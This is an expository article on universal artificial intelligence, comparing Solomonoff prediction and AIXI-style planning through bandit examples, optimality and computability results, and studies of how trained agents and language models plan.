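# Do trained agents plan as well as they predict? Learned systems measured against the Bayesian ideal

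## Prediction and planning as two separate ideals

Universal artificial intelligence studies how an agent with unlimited computing power should behave in an environment it knows nothing about. The field's standard answer is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a combination of two older ideas, Solomonoff's theory of induction and general reinforcement learning. One half of the agent predicts what the environment will do by averaging over every hypothesis that a computer program could express. The other half chooses actions by working through every possible future to a fixed depth, and no real computer can do either the averaging or this search exactly.

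Prediction and planning are logically independent, so an agent can predict perfectly and still plan poorly. Developers train systems such as language models mostly to predict, and these systems do it very well. It is much less clear whether they also choose actions well, measured against the ideal for planning, and a high score on a task doesn't settle the question.

### The loop of action and reward

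*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) describes the problem as a loop in which the agent performs an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's only information is its history, the record of past actions, observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that maps any history to a next action. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can up to some horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count when it chooses an action.

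An environment here is a probability distribution over observations and rewards given the actions so far. The only restriction is that an action can't affect what came before it. This definition covers mazes, card games and computer terminals, and it allows environments to change over time.

### Predicting with every program at once

Suppose a function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and a learner has seen that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess that f(0) = 0. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use this example to show how little the data alone determine. There are 19<sup>16</sup> functions that fit the three observations, and exactly 19<sup>15</sup> of them give each possible value of f(0). For example, a cubic polynomial (in arithmetic modulo 19) fits the observations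 and gives f(0) = 9. To prefer 0, a learner needs a bias that doesn't come from these data.

Ray Solomonoff's proposal of 1964 was a bias towards short programs. The machinery is a Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses and weights each by its probability given the data so far. In the notation of Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, the mixture gives a sequence x the probability

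$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$$

where μ<sub>i</sub>(x) is the probability of x under hypothesis i and w(i) is that hypothesis's prior weight. Each new observation multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis had given to it, and a rescaling brings the total back to one. Hypotheses that forecast well gain weight at the expense of the rest.

Solomonoff induction is this mixture taken over all computable hypotheses, with a prior that halves with every extra bit of program length. If only two programs fit the data, one of 10 bits and one of 15, the shorter would have 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times the weight of the longer. If they predicted different next symbols, the mixture would give the shorter program's symbol a probability of 32/33, or about 0.97. The full mixture weights infinitely many programs in the same way.

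### Looking ahead, and the AIXI formula

An agent needs a way to turn probabilities into a choice of action, and expectimax does this by looking ahead. It uses a tree that branches on what the agent might do, then on what the environment might return, and so on to the horizon. It works backwards from the leaves, averaging over outcomes according to their probabilities where the environment responds, and taking the maximum where the agent acts, because the agent will be free to choose the best action at that point.

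AIXI is expectimax on top of a Solomonoff-style mixture. Veness and colleagues write the action it takes at time t as follows (the labels underneath mark the two halves):

$$a_t^*=\underbrace{\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_tr_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]}_{\text{planning}}\;\underbrace{\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}}_{\text{prediction}}$$

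The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal computer, q is a program for it, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The last sum runs over the programs that take the agent's past and imagined future actions as input and print exactly the observations and rewards of the real past, followed by those of one imagined future. Each such program adds 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> to that future's weight. Programs that get any past observation wrong add nothing, and this exclusion is the only Bayesian updating required. Everything to the left of the sum applies the alternating tree of maxima and averages to total reward, extending m steps beyond the present one.

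Veness and colleagues call the two parts "planning" and "learning", and Aslanides and Everitt (2018), in *AIXI Tutorial Part II*, divide the value formula in the same way. To build a version of AIXI that could run, Veness and colleagues replaced each part with a separate algorithm. For prediction they used Context Tree Weighting, a data compression method that mixes over many models with short memories. For planning they used a tree search that samples possible futures, mostly from the promising ones. An engineer could improve either algorithm without changing the other.

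Prediction and planning do interact at one point. As the agent looks further ahead in the search tree, it must update its beliefs on the imagined observations, since by then it would have learned from them. Veness and colleagues single this out as the main subtlety in adapting ordinary tree search to an agent that doesn't know its environment. Without these updates, the agent can't value an action for what it would learn by taking it.

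### What researchers use an incomputable agent for

AIXI's main use today is as an upper bound. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses it this way to reason about machines far more capable than people. Extrapolating from current systems is one approach, but later systems may look quite different, so the report also bounds the possibilities from above. The measure is the Legg–Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

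This bound is easy to misuse, and Genewein and colleagues attach two conditions. First, AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison with a trained language model uses an AIXI that has already processed the same training data. Second, AIXI is best only on average, so a specialised system may beat it on a particular benchmark.

They also treat prediction and planning differently. They argue that training a large model to predict internet text can count as a resource-limited approximation of universal prediction, one that improves with scale. For planning, the AIXI recipe would suggest adding explicit planning on top of the predictor. They call it "an open question at the moment" how far the software around today's agents does this, or how far models that developers fine-tune by reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever earned reward) come to make decisions implicitly.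 They list robust planning among the things today's models still do unreliably.

### Two arms, two pulls

A small gambling problem shows the difference between prediction and planning. A player faces a machine with two arms. Arm A pays 1 with a known probability of 0.55. Arm B pays 1 with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know, and the player's prior is uniform, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under the Bayesian mixture over those values, the probability that B pays next after s successes and f failures is (s+1)/(s+f+2). This is 1/2 before any pulls, 2/3 after one success, and 1/3 after one failure.

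With two pulls, the whole tree fits in a few lines.

- Pull A first. The expected payoff is 0.55 and the result teaches nothing, so the second pull offers the same choice of 0.55 against 0.50. A wins again, and the total is 1.10.
- Pull B first. The expected payoff is only 0.50. Half the time B pays, its estimate rises to 2/3, and the best second pull is B again, worth 0.667. Half the time B fails, its estimate drops to 1/3, and the best second pull is A, worth 0.55.

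The second branch comes to

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac23\right)+\tfrac12\left(0+0.55\right)\approx 1.108.$$

A greedy agent takes whichever arm looks best now, so it pulls A twice, for an expected reward of 1.10. An expectimax agent tries B first, for an expected reward of 1.108. Both start from the same prior and update it by the same rule, so both would assign B the same, exactly correct probability at any point in any game. No test of prediction could distinguish them, and the difference in reward comes entirely from planning.

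The extra 0.008 comes from what the player learns by trying B. The first pull of B gives up 0.05 in immediate reward, but half the time it reveals that B is the better second pull, with an expected reward of 0.667 instead of A's 0.55. This adds about 0.058 on average. The gain in later reward from what the player learns from an action, separate from the action's immediate reward, is called the value of information. With two pulls, it barely exceeds the loss. If A gave 0.56, the expectimax agent would not try B.

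With a third pull, the player has more chances to use what it learns from trying B. After a success on B, the best continuation over the remaining two pulls has an expected reward of 1.35. After a failure, the player returns to A for 1.10. Trying B first is therefore worth ½(1 + 1.35) + ½(1.10) = 1.725, against 1.65 for the greedy agent. B is now worth trying as long as A's expected reward per pull is less than about 0.59. As the number of pulls grows, the best achievable average approaches 0.651 a pull, while the greedy agent's average stays at 0.55.

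Look-ahead produces this gain only if the agent updates its beliefs inside the search tree. An agent that searched both pulls exhaustively but kept B's probability at 0.50 would choose A both times and score the same as the greedy agent.

A horizon that is too short causes similar problems in richer settings. Aslanides and Everitt demonstrate a Bayesian agent in a maze where it loses 1 point for each move and 5 for hitting a wall, and where certain tiles give 100 points at random, some more often than others. The agent explored efficiently and learned the layout quickly, but it settled into a routine that was only locally optimal because the benefit of exploring further lay beyond its horizon.

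### Four things "approximates planning" could mean

Nobody can inspect a trained network and find an explicit expectimax tree, so the claim that it approximates planning needs a testable definition. There are four candidate definitions, and networks meet some but not others more often than one might expect.

The plainest test of planning is low regret. Regret is how much less reward an agent earns than a stated optimal policy would. The natural comparison here is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward given the agent's prior, including whatever it gains by learning. This test can be surprisingly insensitive. In the two-pull game, the greedy agent's regret is under one per cent of the available reward. An experimenter would need something like 60,000 games per agent to detect the difference at two standard errors from total winnings alone, but could see it in a single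 game by watching the first pull.

A clearer sign of planning is giving up immediate reward to learn something. A planner does this only when it can still use the knowledge. On the last pull of any game, expectimax takes the arm with the higher estimate, because it can no longer use anything it learns. Genewein and colleagues contrast AIXI on this point with agents that receive a standing bonus for novelty. Such an agent may keep exploring after exploration stops being useful.

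Another test is whether choices improve with more computation. In Monte-Carlo tree search, the estimated value of each action approaches the true value as samples accumulate, provided the model is right. If the model is wrong, the estimates approach the values the actions would have under that model. Some networks produce good actions directly from their weights, without searching at the moment of choice, which researchers call amortised planning. Such a network has no search to extend, so it can fail this test even when its regret is very low.

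The last meaning of planning is adjusting immediately when goals or rules change. A planner with a correct model needs only the new goal or rule to recompute its plan and choose the right next action, without more trial and error.

An agent's earnings alone aren't enough to tell whether it plans, because a heuristic, a rule for acting that works in familiar cases and doesn't come from look-ahead, can earn as much as a planner. One such rule for the two-armed machine is to pull B until it fails, then pull A for the rest of the game. This rule uses no probabilities and doesn't look ahead.

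| Pulls in the game | Greedy | B until it fails, then A | Expectimax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.100 | 1.108 | 1.108 |
| 3 | 1.650 | 1.725 | 1.725 |
| 4 | 2.200 | 2.338 | 2.342 |

The rule is optimal in games of two or three pulls. In games of four, it makes one mistake. After two successes and then a failure on B, it switches to A, even though B's estimate is still 3/5, which is higher than A's. A network trained only on games of two or three pulls could therefore learn this rule and reach the highest possible reward without learning anything that anyone would call planning.

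The difference between the two agents shows when the game changes. If both are told that A now pays 0.75, with two pulls to go, expectimax takes A twice, for an expected total of 1.50. The rule still starts with B, for an expected total of 1.21. In very long games where A pays 0.55, the rule's average falls back towards 0.55 a pull, since almost any arm eventually fails.

With a less crude shortcut, an agent would make no mistakes on the familiar game. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, point out that every Bayes-optimal policy can take the form of a state machine, which keeps a summary of the past and maps each summary to an action. For arms that either give a reward or don't, the summary is only the number of successes and failures on each arm. A network could therefore hold the complete optimal policy as something close to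 a lookup table. A person or a training process would have done the planning beforehand, and the network would not need to plan when it acts.

An agent can also behave well in the long run without a search tree. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a universal agent, AIQI, that never simulates its environment. It uses Solomonoff-style induction to predict how much future reward it will collect after each available action, then takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from an occasional random one. Under certain technical conditions, its behaviour eventually becomes arbitrarily close to optimal. The division between prediction and planning is therefore not fixed, since the predictor can do nearly all the work of planning. This long-run result does not show how such an agent would respond to a sudden change of rules, which is another reason to keep the four meanings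 separate.

### Three answers about trained systems

Researchers disagree about how close real systems come to the ideal. Some hold that training drives both prediction and planning towards it. The clearest evidence for this comes from Mikulik and colleagues, who trained small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks. The tasks were all simple enough that the optimum could be calculated, and the networks' behaviour was "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayes-optimal agent's. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Average performance over many randomly drawn tasks estimates the quantity that a Bayes-optimal agent maximises, so a network that fully optimised it would have to be Bayes-optimal.

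AIXI Labs, a small safety organisation, extends the view to much larger systems. In the July 2026 post announcing the organisation, its founders wrote that they believe "long-horizon continual RL agents converge towards some version of AIXI" as those agents grow more powerful. They added that the claim needs more rigour and that they weren't sure how faithful the convergence would be. Their open problems include how to model an agent that reasons about itself as it improves, and how limits on computation interact with the preference for simplicity. One commenter accepted that theorists could define a sequence of agents converging to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to expect this of systems that companies train in the usual way. The commenter argued that developers in practice use reward as a signal to shape behaviour over short episodes, whereas reward has no such role in the problem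 AIXI solves. The objection has force, because twenty-step bandit games are very different from continual learning over long horizons, and the bandit results can't support the larger claim alone. The case for using AIXI as a standard also comes from a fairly small group of people. Hutter, one of the three members of the AIXI Labs team, also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* and the 2011 paper on approximating AIXI.

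Others hold that trained systems come close to the Bayesian ideal in prediction but still act by heuristics. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested language models on bandits and tic-tac-toe. They found that the models explored too little and often failed to act on what they knew, a failure the researchers call the knowing–doing gap. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning increased exploration and narrowed the gap. This last result fits the convergence view fairly well, since heuristic action may only reflect too little training of the right kind.

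Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, turn the idea into a measurement. Their starting point is that outputs alone can't show why an agent failed: it may have misread the situation, wanted the wrong thing, or had the right information and not used it. They estimate what a model believes about its situation (from its internal activations) and how much it values each state (from its choices). The belief–action gap of an action a is then

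$$R=\max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

where q̂ is the estimated belief over states s, T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, and g is the estimated value. It is the expected value the agent loses by not taking the action that is best by its own lights. In a text-based maze with a key and a locked door, the average gap for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. The decoded beliefs became vaguer over the same interval, so a sharper picture of the maze can't explain the improvement. In a few cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway.

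The belief–action gap measures whether an agent's actions agree with its apparent values, so it can be small even when those values don't take the future properly into account. On the two-armed machine, for example, a consistently greedy player would appear to value A's result above B's, because g comes from the agent's own choices. Its gap would be zero even though it earned less reward than the expectimax agent.

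The remaining position is that the Bayesian ideal describes neither prediction nor planning well. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines how a predictive model learns new tasks to infer what it has already learned. A model trained on the board game Othello relied on heuristics rather than on the state of the board. If that is typical, accurate prediction also consists of heuristics that suit familiar situations, and the supposed contrast between good prediction and poor planning disappears.

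Sterkenburg questions whether Solomonoff induction is a sound target for machine learning at all. Any predictor that a computer can run fails on some computable sequence, namely the one that always continues with a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. So no machine can implement a method that handles every computable pattern. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that Solomonoff induction is incomputable but still defend it as the formal optimum of inference. They think frontier systems roughly approximate it, though they describe their evidence as preliminary. They also measure a program's length relative to the information a learner already has, and give up the search for an absolute notion of simplicity.

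These positions imply different results on the two-armed machine. To test them, a researcher can ask a trained model, before each pull, for the probability that B will pay, and then record which arm it chooses. If training improves both prediction and planning, the model should give a probability of one half, start with B, and switch to A when told that A now pays 0.75. If planning lags behind prediction, it should correctly give one half and two thirds but still choose A from the start. If neither is close to the ideal, its probabilities should be wrong when the prior or the wording of the game is unlike anything in training.

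## What theory guarantees for each ideal, and what each costs to compute

The player at the two-armed machine started with the right prior, so its probabilities were correct from the first pull. Solomonoff induction starts with no information about the source of its data, so it must make some errors before its predictions converge. The main theorem supporting it bounds the total of those errors over an infinite sequence. No similarly strong theorem covers AIXI's actions, and the computation its search requires isn't the main reason.

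### Why the mixture's errors have a finite total

Let μ be the true source of a sequence, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A common measure of error at a single step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over what the source may produce next, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the predicted one. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the predictor gives less probability to what actually happens. Solomonoff's own bound, which concerned squared errors, came 14 years after he proposed the method, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. The version for divergence implies his:

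$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\xi(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}\;=\;K(\mu)\ln 2$$

Here ξ is the Bayesian mixture and w<sub>μ</sub> = 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the prior weight of the true source μ. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives the bound from the fact that ξ(x) is at least w<sub>μ</sub>μ(x) for every sequence x, which holds because ξ(x) is a sum of non-negative terms that includes w<sub>μ</sub>μ(x). The ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) is therefore at most 1/w<sub>μ</sub>, however long x is. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, so the logarithm of this ratio is a sum with one term per step. The expected value of that sum is the total divergence, which is therefore at most ln(1/w<sub>μ</sub>).

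For a source with a 100-bit program, the total divergence is at most 69.3, however long the sequence is. If the source is deterministic, the bound also limits the number of mistakes, where a mistake means giving the correct symbol a probability of one half or less. Each mistake adds at least ln 2 to the total divergence, so the predictor makes at most 100 of them.

A different universal computer would assign different program lengths, but a fixed translator lets it run any program written for the old one. If the translator is c bits long, K(μ) grows by at most c for every source μ, and the bound on total divergence grows by at most c ln 2. The constant c can still be large in practice. A million-bit translator could raise the bound on mistakes by a million.

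The guarantee also extends to some decisions. Hutter considers an agent that must choose an answer at each step and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the next symbol. An agent that minimises expected loss under the mixture does nearly as well as one that knows μ. If the source has a 100-bit program and the agent that knows μ loses 1,000,000 in total, the agent using the mixture loses at most about 1,024,000. This result requires that the answers don't influence the sequence, so it applies to a weather forecaster but not to a player choosing between two arms.

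### What survives when a network only approximates the mixture

The theorem applies to the exact mixture, which a trained network can at best approximate. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) extends the bound to predictors whose total expected log loss, on sequences from the mixture itself, exceeds the lowest possible value by η bits. The total squared error in any single environment μ stays finite but may rise by an amount of order η · 2<sup>K(μ)</sup>, which the paper shows is unavoidable in the worst case.

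The construction uses an opening sequence that is very unlikely under the mixture but certain in one particular environment. Suppose the opening's probability under the mixture is 2<sup>−20</sup>, about one in a million, and η is 0.01. A predictor could then guess blindly more than 10,000 times in a row after that opening, even though the continuation is perfectly regular, and still be within 0.01 bits of the optimum overall. Training would hardly penalise these guesses, because the opening almost never comes up.

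The extra error is only of order η when averaged over environments according to the prior. Li and Teng also show that in intermediate cases, where no environment is more than C times as common in testing as in training, the average error is of order log C + Cη. A low average loss is therefore good evidence that predictions are accurate for familiar kinds of sequence, but weak evidence for rare ones. This matters for planning because an agent that plans will often need predictions about situations it has rarely or never seen.

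### Why actions have no matching guarantee

A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it can correct its errors, but an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so a false belief about some other action can last forever. Leike and Hutter (2015) based their negative results in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* on this difference. AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value as it follows that policy, but its estimates for the actions it avoids need not converge.

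Their best-known construction is the "dogmatic prior". Take any computable policy π, an ordinary universal mixture ξ, and a small number ε, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, and that pays nothing forever after the agent's first departure from it. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

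This is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so ν's share of the weight stays at 1/(1+ε). With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99% sure that leaving π would be a disaster, and it values any departure at less than 0.01. It therefore follows π for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. One departure would show that this belief is wrong, but the agent correctly calculates that the risk isn't worth taking.

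The same change of prior barely affects a predictor. Since ξ′ is never less than ξ/200, the bound on total divergence rises by at most ln 200, or about 5.3. But an agent may lose nearly all of the available reward. In an example from Leike and Hutter, the task gives a reward of 1 for each bit the agent predicts correctly, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior earns a third of the available reward, less than it would by tossing a coin. With a horizon of one step, the same agent succeeds because threats about the future don't affect its choices.

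Leike and Hutter consider the machines behind these priors unnatural, but they know of no principle that rules them out. Allowing only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine would still permit a dogma in favour of a simple policy. By their estimates, when ε is 0.01, the translator for the dogmatic machine is about seven bits long in one direction, and its length in the other direction depends mainly on the complexity of the policy π. The rule also leaves open which machine should be the reference.

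Another of their constructions, the "indifference prior", applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime. It scrambles the agent's actions with a random string as long as that lifetime, so every action looks equally good and every policy is optimal. The machine that defines this prior is easier to dismiss, because all of its programs are longer than the agent's lifetime. Solomonoff's guarantee would also be useless on it, since the bound on mistakes would exceed the number of predictions the agent ever makes.

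### Which standard should a planner meet?

Before these results, theorists could say that AIXI was Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a rival did at least as well as some policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must differ after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and 0 forever if it doesn't. This environment is computable because its program needs to contain only one history and one action. The rival does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption. So no policy is Pareto dominated, and Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

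AIXI also has the highest average reward over all computable environments, which is why it is used as an upper bound. This average depends on the universal machine too. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when the weights come from another universal mixture, and that for some choice of weights, doing nothing scores close to the maximum. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

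An alternative is to require good long-run behaviour, whatever the prior. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position. Leike and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau proved, in papers from 2010 and 2013, that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. They attribute this to discounting, because an agent that values later rewards less has to start collecting rewards early, and so stops exploring while it may still be wrong.

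This can happen without a strange prior. Suppose the two-armed machine runs forever and each reward counts half as much as the one before. Arm A, with its known rate of 0.55, is worth 1.10 in total. Trying B once, then staying with it after a success or returning to A after a failure, is worth about 1.108, so the Bayes-optimal player tries B. If the first pull fails, B's estimate falls to 1/3 and another try is worth less than returning to A. The player goes back to A and never leaves, because pulling A gives no new information. If B really pays 90% of the time, one player in ten fails on the first pull and earns an average of 0.55 a pull forever instead of 0.90, even though every choice was optimal given the prior and the discounting.

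Thompson sampling, an early bandit method, fixes this problem. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. After one failure on B, B's rate still has a 20% probability of being above 0.55, so the agent returns to B about one time in five. If B is good, later successes will correct the belief. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the method's expected value converges to the optimum in any countable class of environments, including ones with hidden states.

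The repair has a drawback in short games. In the two-pull game, a player that draws a new hypothesis before each pull earns 1.074 on average, less than even the greedy player's 1.100, because it explores on the last pull too.

Another weakness of long-run optimality is that it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position. Suppose an agent faces two unmarked doors, one leading to reward forever and the other to nothing forever, with no way back. No policy does well in both versions of this world, yet an agent that has walked through the wrong door counts as optimal from then on, since nothing better remains available. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such traps make it impossible in general for regret to grow more slowly than time. Thompson sampling achieves this slower growth only in environments where the agent can recover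 from its mistakes. BayesExp, which adds bursts of deliberate exploration to Bayesian planning, also meets a weak form of long-run optimality, but Leike and Hutter warn that it has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous.

The expectimax calculation itself is also disputed. AIXI treats its own policy as separate from the world it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote, describes agents that also predict their own actions and treat each choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. When two identical copies play a prisoner's dilemma, such an agent may cooperate, because its choice makes it likely that the copy will cooperate too. The standard calculation holds the copy's behaviour fixed and recommends defection, so the two kinds of agent could act differently even if they agreed on every fact about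 the game.

So the ideal for planning is less settled than the ideal for prediction. This causes no difficulty in experiments like those of Mikulik and colleagues, where the tasks come from a distribution the researchers chose, which serves as the prior. But it matters when someone claims that a language model explores too little. A model that never explores might be Bayes-optimal under a pessimistic prior, so the claim is meaningful only if it specifies a prior and horizon, or a long-run standard that the Bayes-optimal policy itself may fail to meet.

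### What each ideal costs

The number of paths expectimax must evaluate grows exponentially with depth. With *a* actions and *o* possible responses at each step, the full tree to depth *m* has (*a*·*o*)<sup>*m*</sup> paths. The two-pull game, with two arms and two outcomes, has 16. With ten pulls there are about a million, and with twenty about 1.1 trillion. A modest video game with 4 actions and 10 distinguishable responses has about 10<sup>32</sup> paths over twenty steps. Updating a mixture of a thousand hypotheses over the same twenty steps takes about 20,000 multiplications.

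Special structure can make the tree much smaller. On the two-armed machine, many paths lead to the same counts of successes and failures on B with the same number of pulls left, so a game of twenty pulls has only 1,540 different decision points. Gittins indices also exploit special structure, letting a player evaluate each arm of a larger bandit separately.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) collects the known results on how far such savings extend. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning is P-complete when the rules are known and the agent sees the full state, so it can be solved in polynomial time but probably can't be sped up much by parallel computation. When part of the state is hidden, deciding whether any policy earns more than a given amount over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve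 with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a fast general method. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that planning under partial observation is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, which means no algorithm can solve every case.

Planning remains PSPACE-complete even when actions only reveal the hidden state and never change it. Choosing what to observe is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as planning when actions can also change that state.

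Prediction in these same environments takes little compute. If the rules are known and there are n hidden states, an agent can update its beliefs after each action and observation with about n<sup>2</sup> multiplications. For 100 hidden states, that is about 10,000 multiplications per step, however long the horizon.

| Environments | Predicting the next observation | Choosing the best action |
| --- | --- | --- |
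| Known rules, visible state | Look up the probabilities | Polynomial time (P-complete) |
| Known rules, hidden state, limited steps | About n<sup>2</sup> operations a step | PSPACE-complete |
| Known rules, hidden state, unlimited steps | About n<sup>2</sup> operations a step | Undecidable |
| All computable environments | Uncomputable, but computable in the limit | Uncomputable; near-optimal action is computable in the limit |

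The contrast nearly disappears in the last row. A quantity is computable in the limit if some program produces a series of guesses that converges to it, even if nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. Solomonoff's predictions are computable in the limit, but AIXI's exact choices are not, partly because two actions may have exactly equal value, and confirming a tie is harder than finding out which of two unequal values is larger. An agent that accepts any action within a fixed small distance of the best avoids this obstacle. Under a suitable definition of value, near-optimal AIXI is then computable in the limit even with an infinite horizon. *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2018) also gives an agent that is computable in the limit and meets the weak long-run standard.

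The proof that AIXI is uncomputable resembles Sterkenburg's argument about predictors. If AIXI were computable, some environment could simulate it and reward it only after it departed from the simulation's prediction. The practical case that planning is harder than prediction depends on the middle rows, where only prediction is easy.

### How a small error in the model grows

A planner depends on its predictions, and a standard result called the simulation lemma limits how much harm prediction errors can do. Suppose a task lasts H steps and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Suppose also that, at every step, the agent's model is off by at most ε in the probability it gives any event, whatever the current state and action. The lemma then bounds how wrong the model can be about the total reward of a fixed plan.

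Imagine running the plan in the world and in the model side by side, with the random events matched as closely as possible. At each step, the two runs separate with a probability of at most ε. After t steps, the probability that they have separated is at most tε. A separated pair can differ by at most 1 in each later reward, so the expected difference in the reward after t steps is also at most tε. The first reward comes before any step, and adding up the rest gives

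$$|V_{\text{world}}-V_{\text{model}}|\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}t\,\varepsilon\;=\;\frac{\varepsilon H(H-1)}{2}\;\approx\;\frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}$$

With an error of 0.01 and 100 steps, this comes to about 50 out of a possible 100. The square appears because an early error affects every later reward. For errors this large, the estimate is a little too high, since two runs can separate only once. The exact worst case is about 37, which occurs, for example, when the model omits a 1% risk at each step of falling into a pit that ends all reward.

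The loss from acting on a bad model can be greater, because the agent may overrate one plan and underrate another. Suppose plan X has no risk of falling into the pit and plan Y has a 2% risk at each step, and the model estimates 1% for both. Each estimate is off by only 0.01, but the two plans look equally good, so the agent may choose Y. It would then earn about 43 on average, instead of the 100 it would have earned with X.

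Solomonoff's theorem doesn't guarantee the small ε this lemma requires. The theorem bounds errors on the history that actually happens, but the lemma assumes accuracy for every action the planner considers. An agent with the dogmatic prior, for example, predicts everything it encounters as well as the ordinary mixture does, yet is completely wrong about what would follow from any other action. The penalty Li and Teng found for rare histories causes a similar problem, because a search through many imagined futures will reach rare ones.

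### What a competent agent must know about its world

The lemma shows that a good model gives good estimates of reward. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result in the other direction, from good behaviour to a good model. The agent is a deterministic policy that receives a goal along with its history. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. Its rules don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there, or a set of alternative sequences. The agent must be competent, meaning that for every goal of up to n subgoals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

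From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to some other state, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent a kind of bet on how often an action, taken in a given state, leads to a particular next state. The agent succeeds if it starts with move a and the action leads to that next state at most k times in the next 100 tries, or if it starts with move b and the action does so more than k times. The agent's first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If it switches from b to a as k passes 30, the transition probability P must be close to 0.3.

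For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most about 0.07 when n = 101 and about 0.007 when n = 10,001. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, whose success rate may be only a tenth of the best possible, reveals P to within about 0.02 when n = 10,001. The bound is less informative about rare events, because a small absolute error can be many times larger than a small P. The result requires goals that take several steps, because an agent that optimizes only for the next step can be optimal without revealing anything about these probabilities.

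Real agents don't meet this condition for every goal. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

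*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments with hidden states. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because an agent could get half the best success rate on either-or goals by tossing a coin for its first move. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, with only two alternatives, are enough for deterministic agents.

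Cifuentes's proof for hidden states shows that the theorem requires little planning. After its first move, the optimal agent acts at random. It has no time limit, so it eventually makes all the required tries, and it only has to work out which side of the bet is more likely to win. It may even achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. He notes that the result could fail if slow success counted for less, and that it does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe.

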